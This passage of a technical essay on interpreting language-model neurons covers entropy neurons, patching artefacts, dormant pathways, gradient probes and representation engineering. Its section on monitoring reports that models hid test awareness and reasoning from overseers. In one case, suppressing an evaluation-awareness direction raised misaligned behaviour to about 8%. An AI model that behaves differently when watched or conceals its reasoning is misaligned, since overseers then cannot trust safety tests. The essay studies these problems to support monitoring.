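| Depletion | Opposite to $u_i$, parallel to $g_i$ | Suppresses "again", often where "meanwhile" or "instead" comes next |
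| Conditional depletion | Opposite to $u_i$, unrelated to $g_i$ | Promotes "these" when the stream favours "today" or "nowadays" but not "these" |
| Proportional change | Parallel to $g_i$, unrelated to $u_i$ | Promotes "when" if words about time are likely but "when" is not |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated to both | Promotes "there" when the stream favours words like "here" |

Readout and control match most closely for the "review" neuron. A high activation indicates that "review" is a likely next word, and raising the activation makes the word more likely.

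Someone who knew only when the "again" neuron fires would misjudge its effect on the output. Judging by its weights, the neuron has a positive activation when the residual stream contains information both for and against "again", and it then makes the word less likely. An experimenter who took it for an "again" detector and raised its activation would get fewer instances of the word. At some other positions where "again" is plausible, such as after "once", the activation is weakly negative, so the neuron subtracts its write vector and makes "again" more likely.

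The "these" neuron responds to text about the present, such as a sentence about how quickly social media tools change. A label based on those texts might be "current times". The neuron's output pushes the model towards one word, "these", which makes sense because "these days" would be a natural way to continue.

In Llama 3.2 3B, about 75% of neurons were in the orthogonal-output class, but this class includes neurons whose output is related to what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze count even a cosine of 0.4 as no relation, although it is a strong one in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. They note that the neurons in this class do not cluster around zero. Over 80% of the neurons with a clear relation were conditional enrichment neurons, which are concentrated in the early-middle layers. In the last few layers of all 12 models,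 the typical neuron wrote slightly against its linear input vector.

The angle between two vectors is also an imperfect guide to whether their meanings are related. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron can therefore use two vectors that look unrelated to check for the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. They did not run ablations, and they picked example neurons from the last few layers that promote or suppress clearly identifiable words. Their neuron classes show how a mismatch between readout and control can arise. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* suggests that the mismatch matters in practice, since it found few learned features that scored high both for capturing inputs and for affecting outputs.

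### Neurons that act through normalisation

Some neurons in the last MLP block change the next-token probabilities even though the output layer uses almost none of their output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu, et al., 2024) explains how these *entropy neurons* work. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

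Before the output layer, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Suppose the stream has a length of 100 without the neuron, and "Paris" leads "Rome" by 5 points. The neuron adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to everything that affects the logits. The stream's length becomes

$$\sqrt{100^2+75^2}=125$$

and the normalisation step divides by 125 where it would have divided by 100. All logits shrink by a fifth, and the lead of "Paris" falls from 5 to 4. The neuron's direct effect on the margin, which treats the normalisation as fixed, is exactly zero. Its actual effect is to lower the odds of "Paris" over "Rome" from about 148 to 55, while "Paris" stays in first place.

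Some neurons affect a model's output mainly through normalisation, by writing to directions that the output layer almost ignores. Stolfo and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 Small, where about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on the logits. Six "entropy neurons" wrote almost exclusively to those dimensions. Mean-ablating these neurons changed the model's loss much more when the normalisation could respond than when it was held fixed. For 100 random neurons, holding the normalisation fixed made no significant difference. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama2-7B.

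In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed one and fine-tuned the models to adjust. The entropy neurons were then inactive, as one would expect if they work through normalisation.

The same work shows that holding normalisation fixed can be a poor approximation for ordinary components too. In the original GPT-2 Small, the estimated direct effects of attention heads on the correct token's logit were off by about half the true effect on average. The error may be smaller for a neuron's effect on a margin, because rescaling can shift all the logits together without much changing the differences between them.

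Entropy neurons also carry information, though not about the next word. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once so that the model could predict the second copy with high confidence. Several entropy neurons changed their activations markedly when the repetition began. When the researchers kept one neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. So the neuron's activation indicates repeated text, but it makes the model's predictions less confident. On ordinary text, this slightly worsens correct predictions and reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. An experimenter who recorded only the top-ranked token would have seen hardly any effect.

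### Entropy neurons and copying

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether these neurons suppress copying from the prompt. They gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer from the context ("Italy"), from memory ("France"), or with something else. They then set a few entropy neurons in the last layer to their average values. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the one in the context, with the average for 100 sets of random neurons in brackets.

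| Model | Switched from memory to context | Switched from another answer to context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying. In four of the five models, ablating these neurons caused more copying than ablating random ones in cases where the intact model gave neither the context's answer nor the one from memory. The evidence that entropy neurons protect the model's memory against a false context is much weaker, since ablating them caused more switches away from memory than the random average only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B. Overall, the ablation changed the source of between 0.1% and 1.0% of answers.

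These switches can't all come from normalisation. The final normalisation in Llama and Mistral models has no constant term, so changing the divisor multiplies all logits by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Tighidet and colleagues always took the top-ranked token, so an answer can switch only if the neurons also write something that the output layer reads. Even a small component like this can reverse the order of two tokens whose logits are almost equal.

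### Effects that the intervention creates

Tighidet and colleagues also tried other replacement values. In Llama-3-8B, setting about ten entropy neurons to their averages changed the source of 0.5% of answers. Setting each neuron to three standard deviations above its average, or to its highest observed value if that was lower, changed 99.5%. Each activation stayed within the observed range, but the model may never produce all those values together, let alone on every prompt. The 99.5% figure shows how much control someone has if they can set the neurons freely, while the 0.5% figure is a better guide to what the neurons do on these prompts.

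Replacing activations with typical values can also be disruptive. In GPT-2, replacing each activation with the neuron's median changed 0.2% of the sources, while using the neuron's most common value changed 93.8%. The most common value of a continuous quantity depends on how one groups the values, so the second result may be an artefact of the calculation. Even so, it is a reason to doubt peak ablation's assumption that the most common activation is the least disruptive replacement.

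Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching, or copying values from one state into another, can combine natural values into an unnatural state. Suppose two coordinates of a model's state always lie within a circle of radius 1, and two inputs give the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, so patching single neurons will eventually produce states that the model never reaches by itself.

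Such states are harmless if later layers ignore the difference. They become a problem when they switch on something that is normally off. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, a positive output means "class A", and one hidden unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

from four inputs. The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and for both of them the unit gives 0. To turn a class B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), into class A, an experimenter adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now gives 0.5, and the output changes to class A. The experiment seems to confirm that the added vector represents class A, but the output changed through a unit that no natural example of class A activates.

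The clearest risk with a single neuron is a large shift, such as the ±10 in the original NEG measurements or the shifts used for the *Neuron Persona Library*.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues argue that an intervention can wake up an unused route even when it copies values from a natural input and seems to change exactly the right thing. Their example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units, and returns $x$:

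$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

$x$ can be read perfectly from the unit $h_1$, but $h_1$ has no effect on the output. The unit $h_2$ is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 but would change the output if set to another value. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose $x=1$, and an experimenter patches from a run with $x=5$. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, and patching $h_3$ changes it to 5. These results correctly identify $h_3$ as the unit that carries $x$ to the output. The experimenter then patches along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. This spreads the difference in $h_1$ across both units, changing the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so this direction appears to carry $x$. But the output changes only because the patch moves information about $x$ from $h_1$, which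 has no effect on the output, into $h_2$, which affects the output but normally holds no information about $x$.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 Small using *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and John then gives something to someone. The model completes the sentence with "Mary", and it does this by tracking which name came first. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

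| What the experimenters patched | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the layer 8 MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activations of that block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later heads hardly read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
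| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP block, the learned direction seems to carry the order of the names, but patching all the block's activations slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction's effect depends on a part of it that provably has no effect by itself. In the residual stream, patching the learned direction, the direction without that part, or all the activations gives similar results. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random numbers, which is hard to explain if the method finds only what the model has learned.

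Dormant pathways may also explain Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work in layers where a fact does not seem to be stored. In GPT-2 XL, edits made with ROME closely resembled interventions on a single direction, and these interventions stopped working without the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. An edit could therefore activate a dormant pathway in almost any MLP block between the layers that read the question and those that produce the answer.

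Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They applied the test of removing the ineffective part to $h_3$, the unit that actually carries $x$, and found that it would count as an illusion too. The direction of $h_3$, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears.

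Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that almost any direction could be trained to produce one fixed answer.

The first objection is valid against the test, but it doesn't address the comparison with patching the whole block. Patching all three units of the small network gives 5, just as patching $h_3$ does, whereas patching the whole block in GPT-2 moves the answer the other way. The small share of changed answers matters less, because several components can each contribute part of an answer's lead. Makelov and colleagues point out that three contributions of this size would be enough to reverse the answer.

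*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how patching a part can have more effect than patching the whole. For small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching everything. If that holds in the GPT-2 example, the rest of the block must contribute about −55%, which outweighs the learned direction's 46.7% and leaves a total of −8%. The direction looks powerful because patching it alone leaves out this opposing effect.

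DAS tends to find such directions largely because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction on film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the last state before the output. Patching that whole state has exactly the same effect as swapping the reviews, but the trained direction had three times that effect. When they changed only the objective, so that it aimed for the true effect, the trained directions had close to the true effect across 14 models.

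Patching one neuron with its value from another prompt cannot combine $h_1$ with $h_2$ in this way, because it changes the activations along only one axis. Patching a selected group of neurons is more prone to this problem. Neurons are also at right angles to each other, so the same addition rule applies. If some neurons in a block add 4 points to a margin and the others subtract 3, patching only the first group shows an effect of 4, although the whole block contributes 1. Experimenters who rank neurons by effect and keep the top twelve will tend to pick from the first group, so they should also patch the whole block for comparison.

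## Does a focus on representation ignore how little a neuron does?

If a neuron can predict a fact well and hardly affect the answer, research that selects neurons by what they represent may seem misdirected. As an argument, the objection runs:

1. Researchers select neurons by how well their activations predict a fact or a skill.
2. A neuron's predictive accuracy doesn't determine its effect on the output.
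3. The effect of one neuron is usually tiny.
4. So research of this kind cannot guide changes to a model.

A focus on representation does leave out how little a neuron does, because no readout score depends on a neuron's slope. But only part of the research has that focus. Wang and colleagues selected skill neurons by how well they predicted task labels, while Dai and colleagues selected knowledge neurons by attribution score, and Yavuz selected neurons by measured effect.

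The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from randomly chosen neurons, and neurons that predict an answer are not a random sample. Patching a neuron changes the output only if its activation differs between the two prompts. A predictive neuron's activation reliably differs, while many random neurons have almost the same activation on both prompts.

Even if all three premises were true, they would support only a weaker conclusion, that an experimenter who wants to change a model shouldn't choose neurons by predictive accuracy alone. A neuron's predictive accuracy can be evidence of its effect without determining it, and small effects can add up when many neurons change together.

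### The complaint about gradients

Zhao and colleagues make a narrower complaint, that studies of skill neurons measured activations and overlooked gradients. This doesn't imply that single neurons are too weak to matter. They even criticise earlier research for concentrating on a small set of neurons that heavily influence the output, which leaves the role of the others unclear. They also object that attribution methods mostly rank neurons without measuring how much the output changes per unit of activation, which someone editing a model would need to know.

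The complaint is a fair criticism of the skill-neuron studies but not of neuron research in general, since Dai and colleagues were already using integrated gradients in 2021. Newer readouts also use gradients. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here relate small changes in one layer's state to changes further on. The original lens averages these tables over many token positions, some of which give very noisy gradients. The new version first groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. However, it reads a layer's whole state, so it reveals little about individual neurons.

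### Skill probes built on gradients

For their own alternative, Zhao and colleagues wrote 22 language tasks as multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, with up to 8,000 questions per task. For each question, neuron and possible answer, they used NeurGrad to estimate the slope of that answer's probability. They trained three kinds of probe on these slopes:

- The *polarity probe* uses only signs. It selects neurons whose slope for the correct answer nearly always has the same sign in the training questions. On a new question, a neuron votes for every answer for which its slope has that sign.
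- The *magnitude probe* compares the slopes for the possible answers. It selects neurons for which the correct answer nearly always has the highest slope, or nearly always the lowest, and each neuron votes for the answer in that place.
- The *tree probe* records which answer has the highest slope at each neuron and feeds this to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. A tree can use combinations of neurons, while the other two probes count each neuron separately.

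Suppose a neuron's slopes for the answers A, B, C and D are 2, 1, −1 and −2 in some small unit, and during training the correct answer's slope was usually positive and the highest of the four. This neuron votes for both A and B in the polarity probe, but only for A in the magnitude probe.

For Llama2-7B, the table compares the magnitude probe with an activation probe built as Wang and colleagues proposed. The first column of numbers gives the accuracy of the model's own answers.

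| Task | Model | Activation probe | Magnitude probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.588 | 0.849 | 0.702 |
| Paraphrases | 0.524 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| Detecting hallucinations | 0.520 | 0.788 | 0.783 |
| Types of names | 0.361 | 0.453 | 0.498 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.610 | 0.613 | 0.639 |
| Facts in five languages | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.637 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that gradients do better on tasks that require knowledge, but the advantage is small. With 1,000 test questions, the difference between two accuracies near 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.022 if the errors are independent, so a lead of 0.026 on commonsense questions could be chance. The magnitude probe led on commonsense and factual questions in three of the four models in which they ran both probes, and trailed slightly in Qwen2.5-7B. The activation probe led on news topics by 0.071 to 0.147 in all four models,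 which is much less likely to be chance.

They also argue that gradients suit tasks with many possible answers, because a neuron has a different gradient for each answer but only one activation. The results on news topics don't fit this argument well, as the dataset normally has four topics and the activation probe did best there. Gradients also take more computation to collect, because exact gradients require a backward pass for every possible answer, while activations come from an ordinary run of the model.

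The two kinds of probe are also more alike than you would expect from their names. NeurGrad includes the sign of the activation, so its sign matches that of activation times gradient, which estimates what a neuron currently contributes to an answer's probability. The polarity probe therefore counts how many of its selected neurons are raising or lowering each answer's probability, but ignores by how much.

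When "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, the sign of the activation is almost all that varies between questions for a neuron in the last block, so the gradient probe becomes an activation probe with its threshold fixed at zero. Wang and colleagues' method sets the threshold at the neuron's average activation, which may work better. In earlier layers, the gradient can vary with the question and may add information that the activation doesn't provide.

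A slope is also specific to a particular answer token. Zhao and colleagues created 12 versions of the paraphrase task and tested whether neurons selected on one version worked on another. Changing the instructions or worked examples made almost no difference to accuracy, but changing the answer tokens lowered it considerably. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' activation-based rankings hardly depended on the label words. Activations therefore seem better suited to representing a skill independently of the words used to answer.

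Zhao and colleagues' three probes predict the correct answer from slopes but don't change what the model answers. The researchers do use slopes for control on prompts about single facts, where shifting the selected neurons raises the correct token's probability. For skills, they write that adjusting the output by tuning neuron values "remains unexplored", and that a skill is harder to modify because slopes vary between prompts.

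Their polarity probe suggests that if a neuron helps the correct answer on nearly every question, whichever answer that is, then multiplying its activation by slightly more than 1 should help the model across the whole task. The paraphrase task would be a good first test because the model's own accuracy there is close to guessing, while the magnitude probe, which uses the same slopes, reached 0.815. Since slopes in Llama2-7B are so small, the test would probably require scaling a great many neurons.

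### Patterns spread over many neurons

One reply is that a model can represent something strongly even if no single neuron does much. Zhao and colleagues found that the best magnitude probe used at most 256 neurons for most skills, but between 512 and 8,192 for tasks about facts. They also ranked all the neurons in Llama2-7B and built probes from successive groups of 64. Accuracy declined slowly down the ranking, and even the lowest groups did better than guessing. If information is this widespread, the effect of one neuron is a poor measure of how much the model depends on that information.

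The arithmetic favours patterns as well. Suppose that a pattern involves $N$ neurons equally and that each adds $g$ to the logit margin per unit of activation. Changing one neuron by 1 moves the margin by $g$. A change of the same length along the whole pattern moves each neuron by $1/\sqrt N$, and so moves the margin by

$$N\cdot\frac{g}{\sqrt N}=\sqrt N\,g$$

With 100 neurons, that is ten times the effect.

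Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons with the features learned by sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2. They started from the premise that neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models use combinations of neurons to represent more features than they have neurons. The table shows how much the correct answer's probability fell, as a share of its original value, when they removed the neurons or features associated with a fact.

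| Units removed | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after an MLP block | 85% | 84% |
| Features of MLP activations | 73% | 78% |
| Features of the residual stream after an attention layer | 42% | 55% |
| Knowledge neurons | 45% | 43% |

Removing the most active feature of the residual stream after an MLP block lowered the probability by about 60%. Removing one neuron lowered it by about 20%, which is smaller but not negligible. The features were also easier to interpret. When a language model predicted activations from a description, its predictions had a correlation with the real values of about 0.6 for these features and less than 0.2 for neurons.

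Part of the advantage may come from the method of removal. Chen and colleagues set neurons to zero directly. To remove features, they converted the model's state into features, set the chosen ones to zero, and replaced the original state with a reconstruction. Reconstruction is imperfect, so some of the damage could occur even with no features removed, and a fair comparison would subtract that damage.

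Residual stream features have another advantage over neurons, because the stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, while a neuron makes only one addition to it. Features of MLP activations are more comparable to neurons, and they still had a considerably larger effect.

Chen and colleagues ranked features by activation alone, without looking at their effect on the answer. In BERT, setting the most active neurons to zero had almost no effect on the recall of facts. Selecting by activity can therefore find influential units if the units are suitable, although a highly active feature does not necessarily predict a particular fact well. The comparison answers the objection to representation in general, but the objection still holds for single neurons, since removing one feature changes many coordinates of the model's state at once.

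### Does the model use what a probe finds?

Research on representation was already examining effects before the term "skill neuron" existed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from a model's internal state and checking whether the model still performs its task. To remove a property, they train a linear probe to predict it, delete the directions the probe uses, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The repetition matters because a new probe can often read the same property after one deletion, as Jiang's experiments showed.

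They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before they removed any directions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the 768-dimensional state. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
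|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, yet removing this information didn't harm word prediction. For types of names, the probe was only about seven points better than guessing, but removing that information lowered word-prediction accuracy by almost 11 points. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't clearly correlate with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the contrast between phrases and names doesn't depend on that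 correlation.

The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. To test whether they had removed too much, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for basic parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing the directions for grammatical relations had also removed other information.

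In the main experiment BERT could see the word it was predicting, so its 94% accuracy is unsurprising. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything. Removing information about where phrases start and end lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 when they removed random directions instead. The model may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries at this stage. It could also have used them in earlier layers, as they suggest. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

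Wang and colleagues examined a similar question by adding noise to groups of skill neurons. Neither method measures the effect of a single neuron, but both test whether the model depends on the information the researchers read from it.

### When does an activation represent something?

Part of the dispute is over the word "represent". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if

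- it carries information about the property (*Information*),
- the system uses that information to perform its task (*Use*), and
- it could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property (*Misrepresentation*).

In Harding's example, a version of BERT trained to judge grammar rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. For this explanation to be true, some activations must normally carry a word's part of speech, later layers must rely on them, and they must be wrong here. The third criterion is there because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes.

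The invented neuron A distinguishes France from Italy perfectly but moves the margin by only 0.03, so the model barely uses the information it carries to name the capital. By these criteria, it would be a poor candidate for a representation of France in that task, though it might be a better one in a task about currencies. A probe alone can show only that a neuron meets the first criterion. A researcher who uses "representation" in Harding's sense can't ignore effects, because the term partly means that the model uses the information. Harding notes that machine learning researchers often call any internal state a representation, and using the term that way implies nothing about the state's effects.

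Philosophers disagree about the exact criteria for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Information and Use but drops Misrepresentation because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also argues that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general. *Use and usability* (2026), which covers brains as well as computers, discusses whether information has to be available to other parts of a system. Information in a convenient format may not count if it never reaches them. Neuron A would pass this weaker test, since later layers could read what it writes. Two neurons whose opposite write vectors cancel would fail it as a pair, even though a probe could read the country from either.

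None of these accounts requires a large effect from one neuron. Harding applies the criteria to patterns of activations, and a model can use a pattern even if changing any one of its neurons has little effect.

### Separate tests for reading and control

To read a concept such as honesty in *Representation Engineering*, Andy Zou and colleagues collect activations on pairs of prompts, take the differences, and find the direction $v$ along which these differences vary most. The dot product of $v$ with a new state gives the reading. For control, they can add the same direction to the state or subtract it:

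$$\text{reading: } R\cdot v \qquad\qquad \text{control: } R' = R \pm v$$

They say a direction that works for reading may not work for control, and that reading gives evidence only of correlation. They list three further kinds of experiment. Stimulating or suppressing the activity tests for a causal effect, removing it tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it after removal tests whether it is sufficient.

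They also found that a *contrast vector* had a significantly stronger effect on the output than the reading direction, which pushes every input the same way. A contrast vector is the difference between the model's states when it processes the same input with two opposing instructions, so it can vary with the input. The best direction for reading therefore needn't be the best one for changing the output, which is a practical reason to keep the two tasks separate.

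Zou and colleagues draw one conclusion that reading a model's internal state can't establish. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, selecting answers by the largest Llama 2 chat model's own probabilities was correct 29.9% of the time. Selecting them by a reading of its internal state was correct up to 69.8% of the time. They attribute much of this gap to dishonesty, in which the model knowingly gives answers that conflict with its own concept of truth. But the gap would also appear if the state contained information about truth that the model didn't use when scoring the answers. Their control experiments, which raised accuracy on the benchmark by 18.1 percentage points, are better evidence that changing such states can affect truthfulness.

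### Monitoring, editing and steering

Someone who only wants to monitor a model can read neurons or directions that have no effect, as long as the readings stay accurate on new data. Accuracy on new data was the problem with Kadir and colleagues' single-dimension detectors, three of which fell below chance on records from another source.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain models completely towards work that can help with safety sooner. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and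 deploy monitors that inspect activations.

Reading activations can be useful even without intervening on them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector, but it doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A plausible description can be wrong, so this kind of monitoring needs independent confirmation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained for the audit's findings.

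Monitoring is therefore limited mostly by its reliability. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood in its *Technical primer* (2026). An effect on the output can be a reason to trust a reading, but it doesn't guarantee that the reading is reliable. Zou and colleagues put more trust in reading methods that also allow control, but Kadir and colleagues' detectors failed even though they had selected those dimensions for having the largest measured effects.

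Steering requires changing something that affects the model's output. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had also become better at recognising the tests. A readout could have revealed that recognition, but not how the model would act without it. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The experiment required that direction to control the model's behaviour, but it didn't require any single neuron to do so.

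Editing also requires changing the model's output, and the change has to carry over to other phrasings without damaging unrelated abilities. Chen and colleagues tested this by erasing private information from models. Their feature-based method succeeded more often than neuron-based ones, generalised better to rephrased questions and did less harm to the model's general abilities. The weak effect of neurons is therefore a practical disadvantage for editing, even if knowledge can be read from them well.

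### Which versions of the charge hold up?

Amnesic probing and representation engineering both test effects, and Wang and colleagues tested them for skill neurons, so the broad criticism that research on representation ignores effects is false. The criticism about gradients is partly right about skill-neuron studies, but the gradient probes haven't shown that adding gradients makes a skill easier to control.

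The objection that a single neuron does too little is valid when someone proposes to edit or steer a model through one neuron without having measured its effect. It does not apply to a monitor that works on new data, and it is only a weak objection to a claim about a pattern of many neurons.

Someone who wants control can still use prediction to decide which neurons to test. In Llama2-7B, testing a shortlist of 300 neurons takes less than a thousandth of the runs needed to test them all. A shortlist based on prediction will miss neurons like the ones in Yavuz's first study, which supported the answer on every question but had nearly the same activation each time. A shortlist based on estimated effects is better for finding the most influential neurons, and gradients can provide those estimates with little computation.

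The criticism holds only for studies that find predictive neurons and recommend them as controls without intervening on them. It applies to gradient probes as much as to activation probes, so researchers also need to intervene on Zhao and colleagues' skill neurons before recommending them for adjusting a skill.
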